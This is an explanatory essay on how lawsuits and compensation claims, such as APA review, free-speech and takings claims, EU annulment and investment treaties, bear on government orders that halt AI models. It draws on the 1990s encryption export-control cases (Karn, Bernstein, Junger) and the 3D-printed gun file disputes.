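# How lawsuits and compensation claims shape the regulation of AI safety

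## How a company can sue a government over a restriction, and what it can win

An emergency restriction is an order that limits or stops the use, sale or release of a technology at short notice, on safety or security grounds. Governments have issued such orders against encryption software, nuclear plants, Chinese telecoms equipment and, since 2025, artificial intelligence. Companies that lose business often go to court, either to have the order cancelled or to make the state pay for the loss. Different courts hear these two claims and apply different tests, so a company can easily have a good case for one and a hopeless case for the other.

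On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models from the AI developer Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Eleven days later, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Who can sue when a government takes an AI model offline, and can they win money?

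A plaintiff in an American federal court needs standing, which means an actual injury that the order caused and that a ruling would repair. The developer plainly has standing, and a customer who loses access probably does too. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint, which relies on a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Investors have a weaker claim to standing, since courts generally leave it to the company to sue over harm to the company. These plaintiffs can choose among the following routes, depending on where they are and what they want.

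| Route | Court | What the plaintiff must show | What it can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the US Administrative Procedure Act | US district court, or an appeals court for some agencies | No authority, faulty procedure or inadequate reasons | Cancellation |
| US constitutional claim | US district court | Breach of a right, such as free speech or due process | A court order, hardly ever money |
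| US tort claim | US district court | A careless or wrongful act outside the exceptions | Damages |
| US takings claim | Court of Federal Claims | The state took private property for public use | Market value, with interest |
| EU annulment | General Court of the EU | No competence, faulty procedure or breach of EU law | Cancellation |
| EU damages | General Court of the EU | A "sufficiently serious breach" | Damages |
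| European property claim | National courts, then the European Court of Human Rights | Expropriation, or a disproportionate burden | Compensation, sometimes cancellation |
| Investment treaty claim | Private tribunal | A treaty breach that harmed a foreign investor | Damages |

### Asking a court to cancel the order

In judicial review, a court decides whether a government act is lawful. Most American suits for judicial review rest on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions. Under the *Right of review* section of the U.S. Code (2017), anyone wronged by an agency's action may sue if the suit seeks "relief other than money damages". This excludes claims for compensation, which remain subject to sovereign immunity, the rule that a claimant can sue a state for money only if the state has consented.

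The U.S. Code also limits court review to final agency action. A letter that binds a company on arrival is final, but a phone call urging the company to withdraw its product is not, so a court has nothing to cancel. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account that, in the days before the June order, officials asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable's safeguards or pull the model, and the company refused. If Anthropic had agreed to pull the model, it would still have gone offline, but there would have been no order to challenge.

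Once the action is final, the plaintiff needs a ground for the suit, and the most powerful is lack of authority. An agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, and an act outside them is called ultra vires. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of the power to halt AI systems across forty legal instruments, lists no such power in the US Executive Order 14409 of 2026, whereas China's 2023 rules on generative AI let officials suspend a service. An American official who wants a model offline may therefore have to rely on a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, raises this objection to the June order. A user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so it is doubtful that the developer has exported anything. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing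 AI R&D*, expect any federal licensing scheme to face a similar challenge to the agency's authority, because under the major questions doctrine courts look for clear words from Congress before they let an agency settle a matter of great economic and political weight.

A company can also argue that the agency did not follow the required procedure. An agency that makes a general rule must normally publish a draft, invite comments and answer them. It can skip these steps for "good cause", and the standard example is a real emergency, so the argument in court is usually about how urgent the situation was.

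The last common ground is that the agency lacked adequate reasons or evidence, in which case a court strikes down the decision as arbitrary and capricious. In a 1983 case on car safety, the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts support their choice. In another case that year, on nuclear waste, it told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Forecasts of what an AI model might let an attacker do surely qualify. But a court needs some reasoning to defer to, and Anthropic complained that the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

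What a win achieves depends on why the court ruled against the agency. If the agency gave inadequate reasons for its order, it can often issue the same order again with better ones. If it had no authority to issue the order, it has to go back to Congress.

Speed matters too, since a company loses customers every week its product is halted. While a case is pending, a court can postpone an agency's action or grant a preliminary injunction, an order that forbids officials to enforce it in the meantime. The plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour relief. Lost revenue does not usually count as irreparable, because damages can compensate for it. But the statute rules out damages here, which helps the plaintiff get an injunction from judges who accept unrecoverable losses as irreparable,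 as some do.

If a lawsuit succeeds, the usual final remedy is vacatur, a court order that cancels the agency's decision for everyone. Since a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, an injunction has generally protected only the parties who sued. A customer who won vacatur of a restriction on a model would therefore restore access for all the other customers too.

Congress can close this route, and it largely has for export controls by exempting decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the ordinary review provisions. The President is also not an "agency" under those provisions, so plaintiffs who object to a presidential order usually sue the officials who carry it out. Without ordinary review, plaintiffs can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an official acted ultra vires, meaning beyond their legal authority. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared an ultra vires claim to a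 Hail Mary pass, a desperate last-minute throw in American football.

### Speech and due process

The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are most suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before something may be published. Whether an AI model counts as speech is unsettled. Mark and Scher argue that courts would probably protect training algorithms, because engineers write them, read them and discuss them with each other, but probably not weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine. In their view, text that a person produces with a model would count as that person's speech. If they are right, the developer's First Amendment claim is weakest against an emergency order to shut down a running model, and the model's users have a stronger claim.

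The same authors distinguish two kinds of restraint. If the government classified AI research and banned its publication, it would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which governments have rarely managed. Requiring a licence to release models would face a less strict test. Courts have accepted licensing since a 1965 case on film censorship, provided that officials decide quickly and a judge can promptly review a refusal.

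A company can claim that the government denied it due process by restricting it without giving it a chance to be heard. The Fifth Amendment requires due process of the federal government, and the Fourteenth requires it of the states. A court weighs the company's interest, the risk that officials have made a mistake, and the government's need to move fast. In an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Mark and Scher think these claims pose little danger to a licensing scheme, but they advise lawmakers to specify when a developer becomes entitled to release a model. The claim is stronger against an order that singles out one firm. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on due process in its dispute with the Pentagon, finding that no urgency excused the lack of a prior hearing.

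A company that wins such a case gets an injunction or a new hearing. In principle, a victim can sue a federal officer personally for violating the Constitution, but the Supreme Court has refused to extend that remedy to any new kind of case since 1980.

### Damages for official mistakes

If a company can recover money for official wrongdoing at all, it is through the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the United States liable for its employees' wrongs much as a private employer would be. The act has a large exception, known as the discretionary function exception. The government keeps its immunity if no statute, regulation or policy dictated what the employee had to do, and the choice was of a kind in which officials weigh social, economic or political considerations. Pulling a product from the market on safety grounds is close to a textbook case of such a choice, so the government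 is immune even if the decision was a bad one.

A plaintiff can get past the exception if an official skipped a mandatory step. In a 1988 case, the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine could proceed with their suit because they alleged that regulators had licensed the vaccine without the test data the rules required. A software company would struggle to do the same, because the statute also excludes claims for misrepresentation and interference with contracts, which cover most of what a company or its customers could allege after a shutdown.

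### When the state has to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and a company can demand that payment through a takings claim. A company seeking more than $10,000 must file within six years in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, which has no general power to cancel the restriction.

A takings claim treats the order as a valid act of government that has to be paid for, so an official who acted wholly without authority has, in law, taken nothing on the government's behalf. A company that persuades one court that Commerce had no power over its model would therefore damage its claim for money in the Court of Federal Claims. It also cannot easily pursue both suits at once, because that court must turn away a plaintiff who already has a suit over the same facts pending elsewhere.

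Judges then ask a series of questions, starting with whether the plaintiff had property. Land, machines and shares qualify, and trade secrets have qualified since 1984. A customer's contract is much less likely to support a claim. In 1923 the Supreme Court rejected a claim from a company that had a contract for cheap steel plate, after the government requisitioned the mill's entire output. The justices reasoned that the government had taken the steel, while the buyer had only lost the benefit of its contract. A customer in Legion's position could hope to have an order cancelled but is unlikely to win compensation.

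Most cases depend on whether the government has seized property or only restricted its use. If the state acquires the property, it must pay, however good its reasons and however small the piece. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take 50 percent of the stock of the major AI producers, as a "one-time 50 percent tax". *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that stock is private property, that control of the firms was a main object of the plan, and that calling it a tax changes neither fact. The Supreme Court has found a taking where New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. Acquiring half of a company's stock is much more clearly a taking, although the post concedes that the line between a tax and a taking can be unclear in other cases.

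When a rule restricts how owners use their property but leaves it in their possession, the state usually owes them nothing. The exception is a regulatory taking, in which the rule limits use so severely that the state must compensate the owner. A company can claim both an appropriation and a regulatory taking in the same suit. According to the LawAI commentary on xAI's suit against a California law on training data, xAI called the law an outright appropriation and, failing that, a regulation that destroys much of its property's value.

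A rule that leaves land with no economically beneficial use automatically counts as a taking. This principle comes from the case of David Lucas, who bought two beachfront lots in South Carolina for $975,000 in 1986 and lost the right to build on them two years later. The trial court awarded him $1,232,387.50. The Supreme Court endorsed the principle in 1992 but kept it so narrow that an owner who loses 95 percent of the land's value falls outside it. The principle also appears to cover only land. When Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers, the Court found no taking, even though traders could no longer sell their stock.

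Everything else goes to the balancing test in the Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to put a 50-storey office building on top of it, and the city's landmarks commission refused. The justices weighed three factors:

- the economic impact on the owner;
- how far the rule interfered with the owner's investment-backed expectations, meaning what a reasonable investor had counted on when putting money in;
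- the character of the government's action, which points towards a taking when it resembles a physical invasion and away from one when it adjusts burdens across society for the common good.

The railway lost. It could still earn a reasonable return from the terminal, and the city let it transfer its unused building rights to nearby sites. The test's factors have no fixed weights. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) calls the meaning of the third factor "often mysterious", and the Supreme Court has offered little guidance on applying it to anything other than land.

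### Emergencies and dangerous products

One of the government's two old defences to a takings claim is that the banned use is harmful. When Kansas banned the making of beer, a brewery owner demanded payment. The Supreme Court refused in 1887, holding that a ban on a use the legislature has found injurious to health, morals or safety is not a taking. The later ruling for Lucas narrowed this defence for land that loses all its use. The government must now show that existing property or nuisance law already forbade the use, and cannot simply declare it harmful. For other kinds of property the defence has kept much of its strength, and lower courts now tend to treat it as part of the question of what the owner could expect. A federal appeals court did so when South Carolina outlawed video poker machines after allowing them for decades. It held that the machines' owners worked in a heavily regulated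 trade and had to expect new rules.

The other defence is necessity. As Japanese forces closed in on Manila in 1941, the US Army demolished the oil companies' terminals there to keep the enemy from using them. The government later paid for the fuel, but in 1952 the Supreme Court held that it owed nothing for the terminals. The government did have to pay when it took over coal mines during the same war to prevent a strike. In that case, officials had taken physical possession of the mines, and there was no immediate enemy threat. A national-security motive has therefore not excused the state from paying for what it seizes when there is no immediate danger.

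Courts give the government much more leeway when it only imposes restrictions, though the Supreme Court has not decided a takings case about national security since 1978. Musser lists emergencies and public health among the possible "outs" for AI rules, but cautions that only litigation will show how far they extend. A model that attackers can already use to break into hospitals resembles the Manila terminals, while one that a tester thinks might help with minor intrusions is closer to the coal.

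### A temporary halt, worked through

Suppose a government halts a profitable coding assistant for four months while it investigates a security flaw. Without the order, the product would have been worth $3 billion. The company loses $200 million in profit from the halt and another $300 million from customers who leave for good.

The court cannot consider the four months alone, even though the company lost everything in that time, because the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The planning agency for Lake Tahoe, where the water was clouding as building spread, had stopped virtually all construction on sensitive land for 32 months while it drew up a plan. Some 400 owners of vacant lots and an association of about 2,000 landowners argued that a ban on all use is a taking however long it lasts. They had given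 up any argument under the Penn Central factors, so they could win only if the Court accepted this automatic rule. The Court rejected it by six votes to three. Justice Stevens reasoned that a court cannot treat 32 months of ownership as a separate piece of property and then find that piece wholly destroyed, because every permit delay would then count as a total ban. Land also recovers its value once the prohibition ends.

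For the coding assistant, the loss is therefore $500 million out of $3 billion, about 17 percent. Landowners have lost 75 percent or more of their property's value to zoning and similar laws without compensation, so the first factor favours the government.

The second factor depends on when the developer invested. A developer who invested when nobody regulated such products could say that a shutdown was unforeseeable. One who launched after June 2026 would find that hard to argue. The third factor again favours the state, because it has acquired nothing and acted for safety. But in the Tahoe case the ban applied to everyone with sensitive land, and Stevens thought this lowered the risk that the authorities would single out individual owners. A letter to one company, while its rivals go on selling similar products, lacks that safeguard.

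The company would probably lose. A 2009 decision about product sales rather than land also suggests this. Federal officials had restricted an egg producer's sales after salmonella turned up on its farms. The appeals court for takings cases reversed an award of several million dollars to the producer, giving great weight to the protection of public health.

A much longer halt would make the case closer. The Supreme Court said that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", and its argument that property regains its value once a ban ends fits an AI model badly. A lakeside lot is as good after 32 months as before, but a leading AI model withheld that long would be outdated, so a "temporary" order could destroy nearly all its value. Chief Justice Rehnquist's dissent would also help the company. He pointed out that the "permanent" ban in the Lucas case had lasted less than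 two years, and that a government which leases land for a few years has to pay rent. Even so, the automatic rule for total losses seems to apply only to land, and the company would still have to win under the three-factor test.

### Europe and the investment treaties

*The Law of Stop* cites Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine providers that don't comply. A company normally has two months to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul a binding decision, and it can also ask the court to suspend the decision until the court rules.

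To win damages, a company must prove that an EU institution broke a rule meant to confer rights on individuals, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused the loss. A breach is sufficiently serious if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion. Judges consider how clear the rule was, how much discretion it left, and whether the error was excusable or deliberate. In 2002 the British travel company Airtours persuaded the court to annul the Commission's veto of its merger with a rival. Six years later the court refused it damages because the errors in the veto decision were not grave enough. The same test applies to national governments, which sometimes pay. Britain settled with a group of Spanish-controlled fishing companies for about £55 million after an unlawful nationality rule had shut out their boats.

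European constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights also protect property. Expropriation, a taking of property similar to seizure in American law, calls for compensation, and a German statute that authorises it must itself provide for payment. A restriction on use needs only a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's burden. Sometimes the state can strike that balance only by paying something or allowing time to adjust. European judges therefore have an option between full compensation and none, which American takings law mostly lacks.

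Foreign investors may also be able to use investment treaty arbitration, in which an investor from one country brings a claim against another country before a private tribunal, under a treaty between the two states. Common grounds are expropriation and a failure to give "fair and equitable treatment". Tribunals ordinarily award money and leave the measure in place, and claimants can enforce an award against state assets in most of the world. Many tribunals accept that good-faith, non-discriminatory safety regulation is not expropriation. An American company cannot bring a treaty claim against the United States. It could bring one against Poland, but no treaty gives it the right to arbitrate against Germany or France. A firm that sells access to a model from servers at home may also have no "investment" in the country that bans it.

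### Cancelling an order and putting a price on it

A regulator that loses a judicial review case has to stop enforcing the restriction. Officials cannot pay compensation to keep an order that a court has vacated, and a court can issue a preliminary injunction within days. The company can return to the market but gets no compensation for the weeks it was shut out.

A regulator who loses a takings case may keep the restriction in force if the government pays compensation. Courts will not normally block a federal measure as a taking while the owner can sue for compensation. If the government then withdraws the restriction, it stops owing further compensation but must still pay for the period already past. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that "no subsequent action by the government" could remove that duty. Any payment comes late. The Lake Tahoe owners sued in 1984 and finally lost in 2002.

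It also matters who pays the compensation. In the Lake Tahoe case, Justice Stevens worried that the cost "may force officials to rush through the planning process" or give up moratoria altogether, but he was thinking of planning bodies with limited budgets. The Treasury pays takings judgments against the United States out of a standing fund, so the federal official who signed the order may never see the cost in the agency's accounts.

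Musser advises lawmakers to protect AI laws that might take property by writing a compensation procedure into them. A court then has a reason to let the law stand and send the company through the procedure to have its property valued. Without such a procedure, a judge who finds that a state has taken property may strike down the whole statute.

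## Encryption: the American export controls of the 1990s

Free-speech challenges to regulation were tested longest in the fight over encryption, the scrambling of data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States gathers much of its foreign intelligence by intercepting messages, and good encryption makes the intercepts useless. For decades the government therefore kept cryptography on the United States Munitions List, which names military goods that nobody may export without a licence. The list covered tanks, body armour, radar and any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy". A federal judge in Washington quoted it in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the first of three suits over these controls to be decided.

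The rule caused little conflict while armies and spies were the main users of encryption. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish on the subject, and officials grew nervous. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, unofficially warned an engineers' society that a talk by Stanford researchers could break the export laws. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. By the 1990s an ordinary computer could run strong encryption, and one person could publish a program worldwide over the internet.

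A programmer who wanted to publish encryption code could ask the State Department whether it was a munition. If it was, they had to register as an arms exporter and apply for a licence. Posting the code online counted as an export because foreigners could download it. Deliberately breaking these rules was a crime. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the e-mail encryption program PGP, came under criminal investigation after it spread on the internet, as the federal appeals court for the western states mentions in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

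The Commerce Department took over the system at the end of 1996. It had 90 days to decide on an application or pass it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not take a refusal to court. They could appeal within the department, but it only had to answer "within a reasonable time". Printed books stayed exempt.

### Karn's floppy disk

Phil Karn, an engineer at the telecoms company Qualcomm acting on his own account, set out to show how odd the exemption for books was. In February 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contains source code (programs as people write them) for several strong ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code on it, and the department classed the disk as a munition. His appeals inside the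 department lasted until June 1995, and he sued that September.

Judge Charles Richey dismissed the case in March 1996. Karn's main argument was that treating the disk and the book differently was arbitrary and capricious. But the arms export law bars courts from reviewing which items the executive branch puts on the control list. Richey held that this also covered the ruling on a particular disk, since otherwise every disappointed exporter could sue.

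Karn's remaining challenge was constitutional. Richey assumed that source code was speech but still ruled against him. Because the government wanted to keep ciphers from foreign intelligence targets regardless of the ideas the code expressed, Richey applied a lenient test from a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. Under this test, a rule is allowed if it serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens speech no more than that interest requires. Karn pointed out that the ciphers were already available abroad, but Richey called this a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and declined to look into it. Karn had also conceded that typing in code from a book takes more time and effort than using a disk, and Richey considered this reason enough to treat the two differently.

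A ban on judicial review suits a government that acts in a hurry, because judges cannot examine its predictions. But in November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, under a different statute that had no such ban. In January 1997 the appeals court sent Karn's case back for a fresh look at the "arbitrary and capricious" claim, and government lawyers had to acknowledge the change in their next brief, a *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*. A new judge agreed in February 1999 to hear evidence, which Karn (1999) welcomed in *The Applied Cryptography Case*. The rules changed again before the case was decided.

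### Bernstein's four pages

Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley to show that a one-way hash function could be turned into a cipher. Hash functions reduce any input to a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the original. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, a distinction Bernstein thought absurd. Snuffle's code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until somebody supplied the hash function. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the code, his plain-English instructions, and even his academic paper. It dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued in February 1995.

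Judge Marilyn Patel in San Francisco struck down the State Department's licensing rules in December 1996 and the Commerce Department's version in August 1997. She suspended her second order while the government appealed. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her, two to one.

Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers write source code to express ideas exactly and let others test them, much as mathematicians use equations. The government answered that code, unlike an equation, can also control a computer. Fletcher replied that one drop of "direct functionality" could not cancel the protection that expression otherwise enjoys. She noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let officials license what people say to them.

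After finding that the rules affected speech, she concluded that the licensing procedure met neither condition of the 1965 film-censorship ruling, because the President had no deadline and no judge could review a refusal. The rules' only standard was whether an export was "consistent with" national security and foreign policy, which let officials decide as they pleased. The panel therefore held that the rules were a prior restraint that the First Amendment forbids.

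The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. A licensing system with deadlines, criteria for decisions and access to a judge might have survived it. The government's lawyers never argued that Snuffle posed the kind of immediate danger that can justify blocking a publication. Fletcher expressly left open whether the First Amendment protects object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, because neither side had offered evidence about it.

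Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein use source code to exchange ideas, but thought that nearly everyone else who receives it only wants to encrypt their messages. He saw the code as a tool for building a machine. He would have let Bernstein sue over his own work without striking down the rules for everybody. Judge Myron Bright, whose vote gave Fletcher her majority, acknowledged that Nelson's view had some merit.

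On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the opinion, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the court withdrew the opinion, so it no longer counted as precedent. The rehearing never happened. The government loosened the rules, and the court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000. Bernstein continued the suit because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002 the government's lawyer promised that officials would not enforce several parts of them. Patel relied on these promises and dismissed the case in 2003, telling Bernstein he could return if anyone made a concrete threat to enforce the rules. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) said he would return if officials changed their minds.

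### Junger's website

The surviving precedent came from a case that looked weaker. Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, and wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department classed four of his five programs as controlled. It let him export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but said he would need a licence for an electronic copy if the text contained controlled code. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption code is "inherently functional".

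In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three neighbouring states, reversed that decision. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. What the code does still matters when the court then asks whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. Martin used the same draft-card test as Richey but applied it more strictly, requiring officials to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will actually reduce them. He also said that national security can outweigh the right to share code. He sent the case back without deciding whether it did here, because the rules had changed since the oral argument.

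Two appeals courts called source code speech. One of them also struck down the export controls but later withdrew its opinion. The other court's opinion still stands, but it did not rule on the controls.

### What moved the policy

The suits ran alongside a series of policy changes:

| Date | In court | In policy |
|---|---|---|
| March to April 1996 | Karn loses; Patel rules that source code is speech | |
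| October to November 1996 | | White House announces a key-management plan; Clinton moves civilian encryption to Commerce |
| December 1996 | Patel strikes down the State Department's rules | Commerce issues its own rules |
| August 1997 | Patel strikes down the Commerce rules, then suspends her order | |
| 1998 | Junger loses in the district court | Government eases controls on medium-strength products and some business users |
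| May 1999 | Ninth Circuit panel rules for Bernstein | |
| September 1999 | Ninth Circuit withdraws the opinion | White House announces a much looser policy |
| January 2000 | | Commerce issues the looser rules |
| April 2000 | Sixth Circuit rules for Junger | |

A law professor's blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), says the government eased its rules "whenever they looked about to be struck down". The 1996 transfer gives this some support. Clinton signed the order eight weeks after Patel heard argument on the State Department's rules, and parts of it look like preparation for a lawsuit. In the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), he declared that encryption software needed control because of its "functional capacity" and not because of any information it might convey, and the government went on to argue the same in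 all three cases. He also declared that courts could not review the availability of similar products abroad, which was Karn's best factual argument.

But the order also had commercial motives. Clinton's memorandum of the same day, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), cites the growing civilian use of encryption and the value of the market to American firms. The Federal Register (1996) ties the transfer to the October key-management plan, which was meant to make stronger products easier to use. Under that plan, firms got easier terms if their products had key recovery, which lets someone other than the user obtain the key. The government had mostly dropped that demand by 1998. At that point Patel's injunction was on hold, and the only appeals court to have dealt with any of the suits had avoided the constitutional question.

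The January 2000 rules are the better test of the lawsuits' influence. If the suits had driven the rules, one would expect the government to relax the controls it was losing in court, those on source code that academics publish. But the rules also relaxed controls on finished products, which no court had ruled against. After a one-time review, companies could sell encryption products of any strength to private customers in every country except seven under embargo, and could sell widely available retail products to foreign governments.

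Commercial pressure explains the loosening of the controls much better than litigation does. Commerce Secretary William Daley cited "marketplace realities" when he announced the January rules in *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, reported that comparable foreign products were easy to get and that Washington would loosen its rules again if the European Union did. In July 2000 Washington duly announced that it would relax controls on exports to EU members and eight other countries, with no court pressing it to. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces the January rules to a long "tug of war" between the computer industry and the government. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, and Susan Landau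 both worked for Sun Microsystems, one of the companies involved, so they were hardly neutral, but the content of the rules supports their account. The security agencies had also accepted the change, or at least wanted to appear to have. Rachel Chalmers reported at the time that the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told the September 1999 press conference that his side had written the first draft of the new strategy.

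The suits are more likely to have influenced one part of the rules, the treatment of public source code. Anyone could now post publicly available source code without review, as long as they e-mailed the department its web address. These terms were more generous than those for most commercial products and went further than the White House had announced in September. The rehearing in Bernstein's case was pending between the announcement and the rule, but this timing is the only evidence that the suits had an effect. The rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), gives the growth of open-source software as a reason, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* attributes the late changes to criticism from companies, privacy groups and internet advocates. The controls on commercial products would probably have fallen at about the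 same time without the three plaintiffs, but those on public source code might have lasted longer.

### Why nobody was paid

After January 2000 there was nothing left to dispute, and Karn let his case be dismissed as moot. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". He had not wanted money, and none of the three plaintiffs received any for the years in which they could not publish. Karn's lawyers, who had worked free of charge, recovered some of their costs from the government.

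The plainest reason the suits led to no damages is that they mainly sought other remedies. *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, the 1995 complaint drafted by Bernstein's lawyer Cindy Cohn, requested a declaration and an injunction, and Junger requested the same. Bernstein also sued several officials personally, the one kind of constitutional claim that could have led to damages. He agreed to drop those claims for good in June 1996, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

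A takings claim would have been weak anyway. The government had acquired nothing, and the plaintiffs kept their code and copyright and could still sell or teach the code to Americans. They did lose access to foreigners, but the Supreme Court said in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. In 1993 the appeals court for takings cases used similar reasoning to reject the claim of a gun importer whose permits the government had revoked.

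The software companies had lost foreign sales and might have been able to put a figure on their losses, but they preferred lobbying to suing. One reason appears in a 1996 report quoted in the Ninth Circuit's opinion. Vendors saw themselves as "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators" and so had good reason to keep their complaints private. An AI developer may also hesitate to sue officials whose approval it needs for its next model.

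### Files for printing guns

The next big fight over code and the Munitions List was about firearms. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down while officials decided whether they were technical data that needed an export licence. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times. The group complied, waited two years for a decision and sued in May 2015.

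Defense Distributed asked for a preliminary injunction, but in 2016 the federal appeals court for Texas refused by two votes to one, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that if Defense Distributed eventually won, it would have lost only some time, whereas files posted in the meantime would remain available abroad permanently even if it lost. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she considered the restriction a clear prior restraint on a domestic publisher.

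The government had won every ruling in the case when it settled in June 2018. It promised to take such files off the list, allowed the group to publish in the meantime and paid nearly $40,000 towards its costs. A group of states, led by Washington, sued at once, and a judge in Seattle blocked the permission to publish on 31 July, the day before Wilson planned to post the files. In November 2019 the same judge cancelled the permission because the State Department had given no reasoned explanation for changing its view of the danger and had not notified Congress. A regulator that settles with a company can face a second suit from people who want the restriction kept.

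In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms and their design files to the Commerce Department, as it had moved encryption in 1996. Commerce's new rules require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online. The states sued again and won an injunction, but the Ninth Circuit threw it out in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The 1996 transfer had reopened Karn's case because it put encryption under a statute with no ban on review. Since the export law of 2018, a move to Commerce no longer makes court review possible.

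In another suit of those years, *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), a law firm wanted to teach export law using technical data already in bookshops and libraries. The State Department had suggested that data made public without its permission still needed a licence. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, read the rules as not covering the firm's plans and dismissed its constitutional challenge as moot, so this suit also ended without a ruling on the constitutional question.

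### Are model weights speech?

The programs that train an AI model are source code, and *Junger* covers them directly. Weights are a harder case because nobody writes them. The training program sets billions of numbers by repeated small adjustments, and a person who opens the file sees only those numbers. Fletcher's reason for protecting source code, that people write it for other people to read, seems not to apply. Weights look more like the object code that she left undecided, and most people download them to run them, which makes them similar to Nelson's encryption machine. Mark and Scher, whose article on AI research the previous section discussed, expect courts to leave weights unprotected for broadly these reasons.

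There is also a respectable case that sharing model weights is speech. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that sharing information is speech, in a dispute over records of which drugs doctors prescribe, and people don't read those records as prose any more than they do weights. Researchers exchange weights to study them. They look for the features a model has learned, alter them and publish the results, and a paper about a model is hard to check without the model. Fletcher also left the object-code question open for lack of evidence, which suggests that enough evidence could settle it. Bernstein's lawyers filed fifteen declarations on a single day in July 1996, several from well-known programmers and computer scientists, and the government offered nothing to rebut the claim that cryptographers communicate in code. A plaintiff who wanted to publish weights could try the same approach. The government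 would surely bring its own experts this time, and they could truthfully say that even specialists understand only a small part of what the weights encode.

Whether model weights count as speech may matter less than either side supposes. The Second Circuit held in 2001 that a program for unscrambling DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it because the law was aimed at what the program did. Under that approach or *Junger*'s, a government that restricts a model because it helps people break into computer networks could make a similar argument. It would have to show that the danger is real and that the restriction reduces it, and the second is hard to show if people abroad can already download an equally good model.

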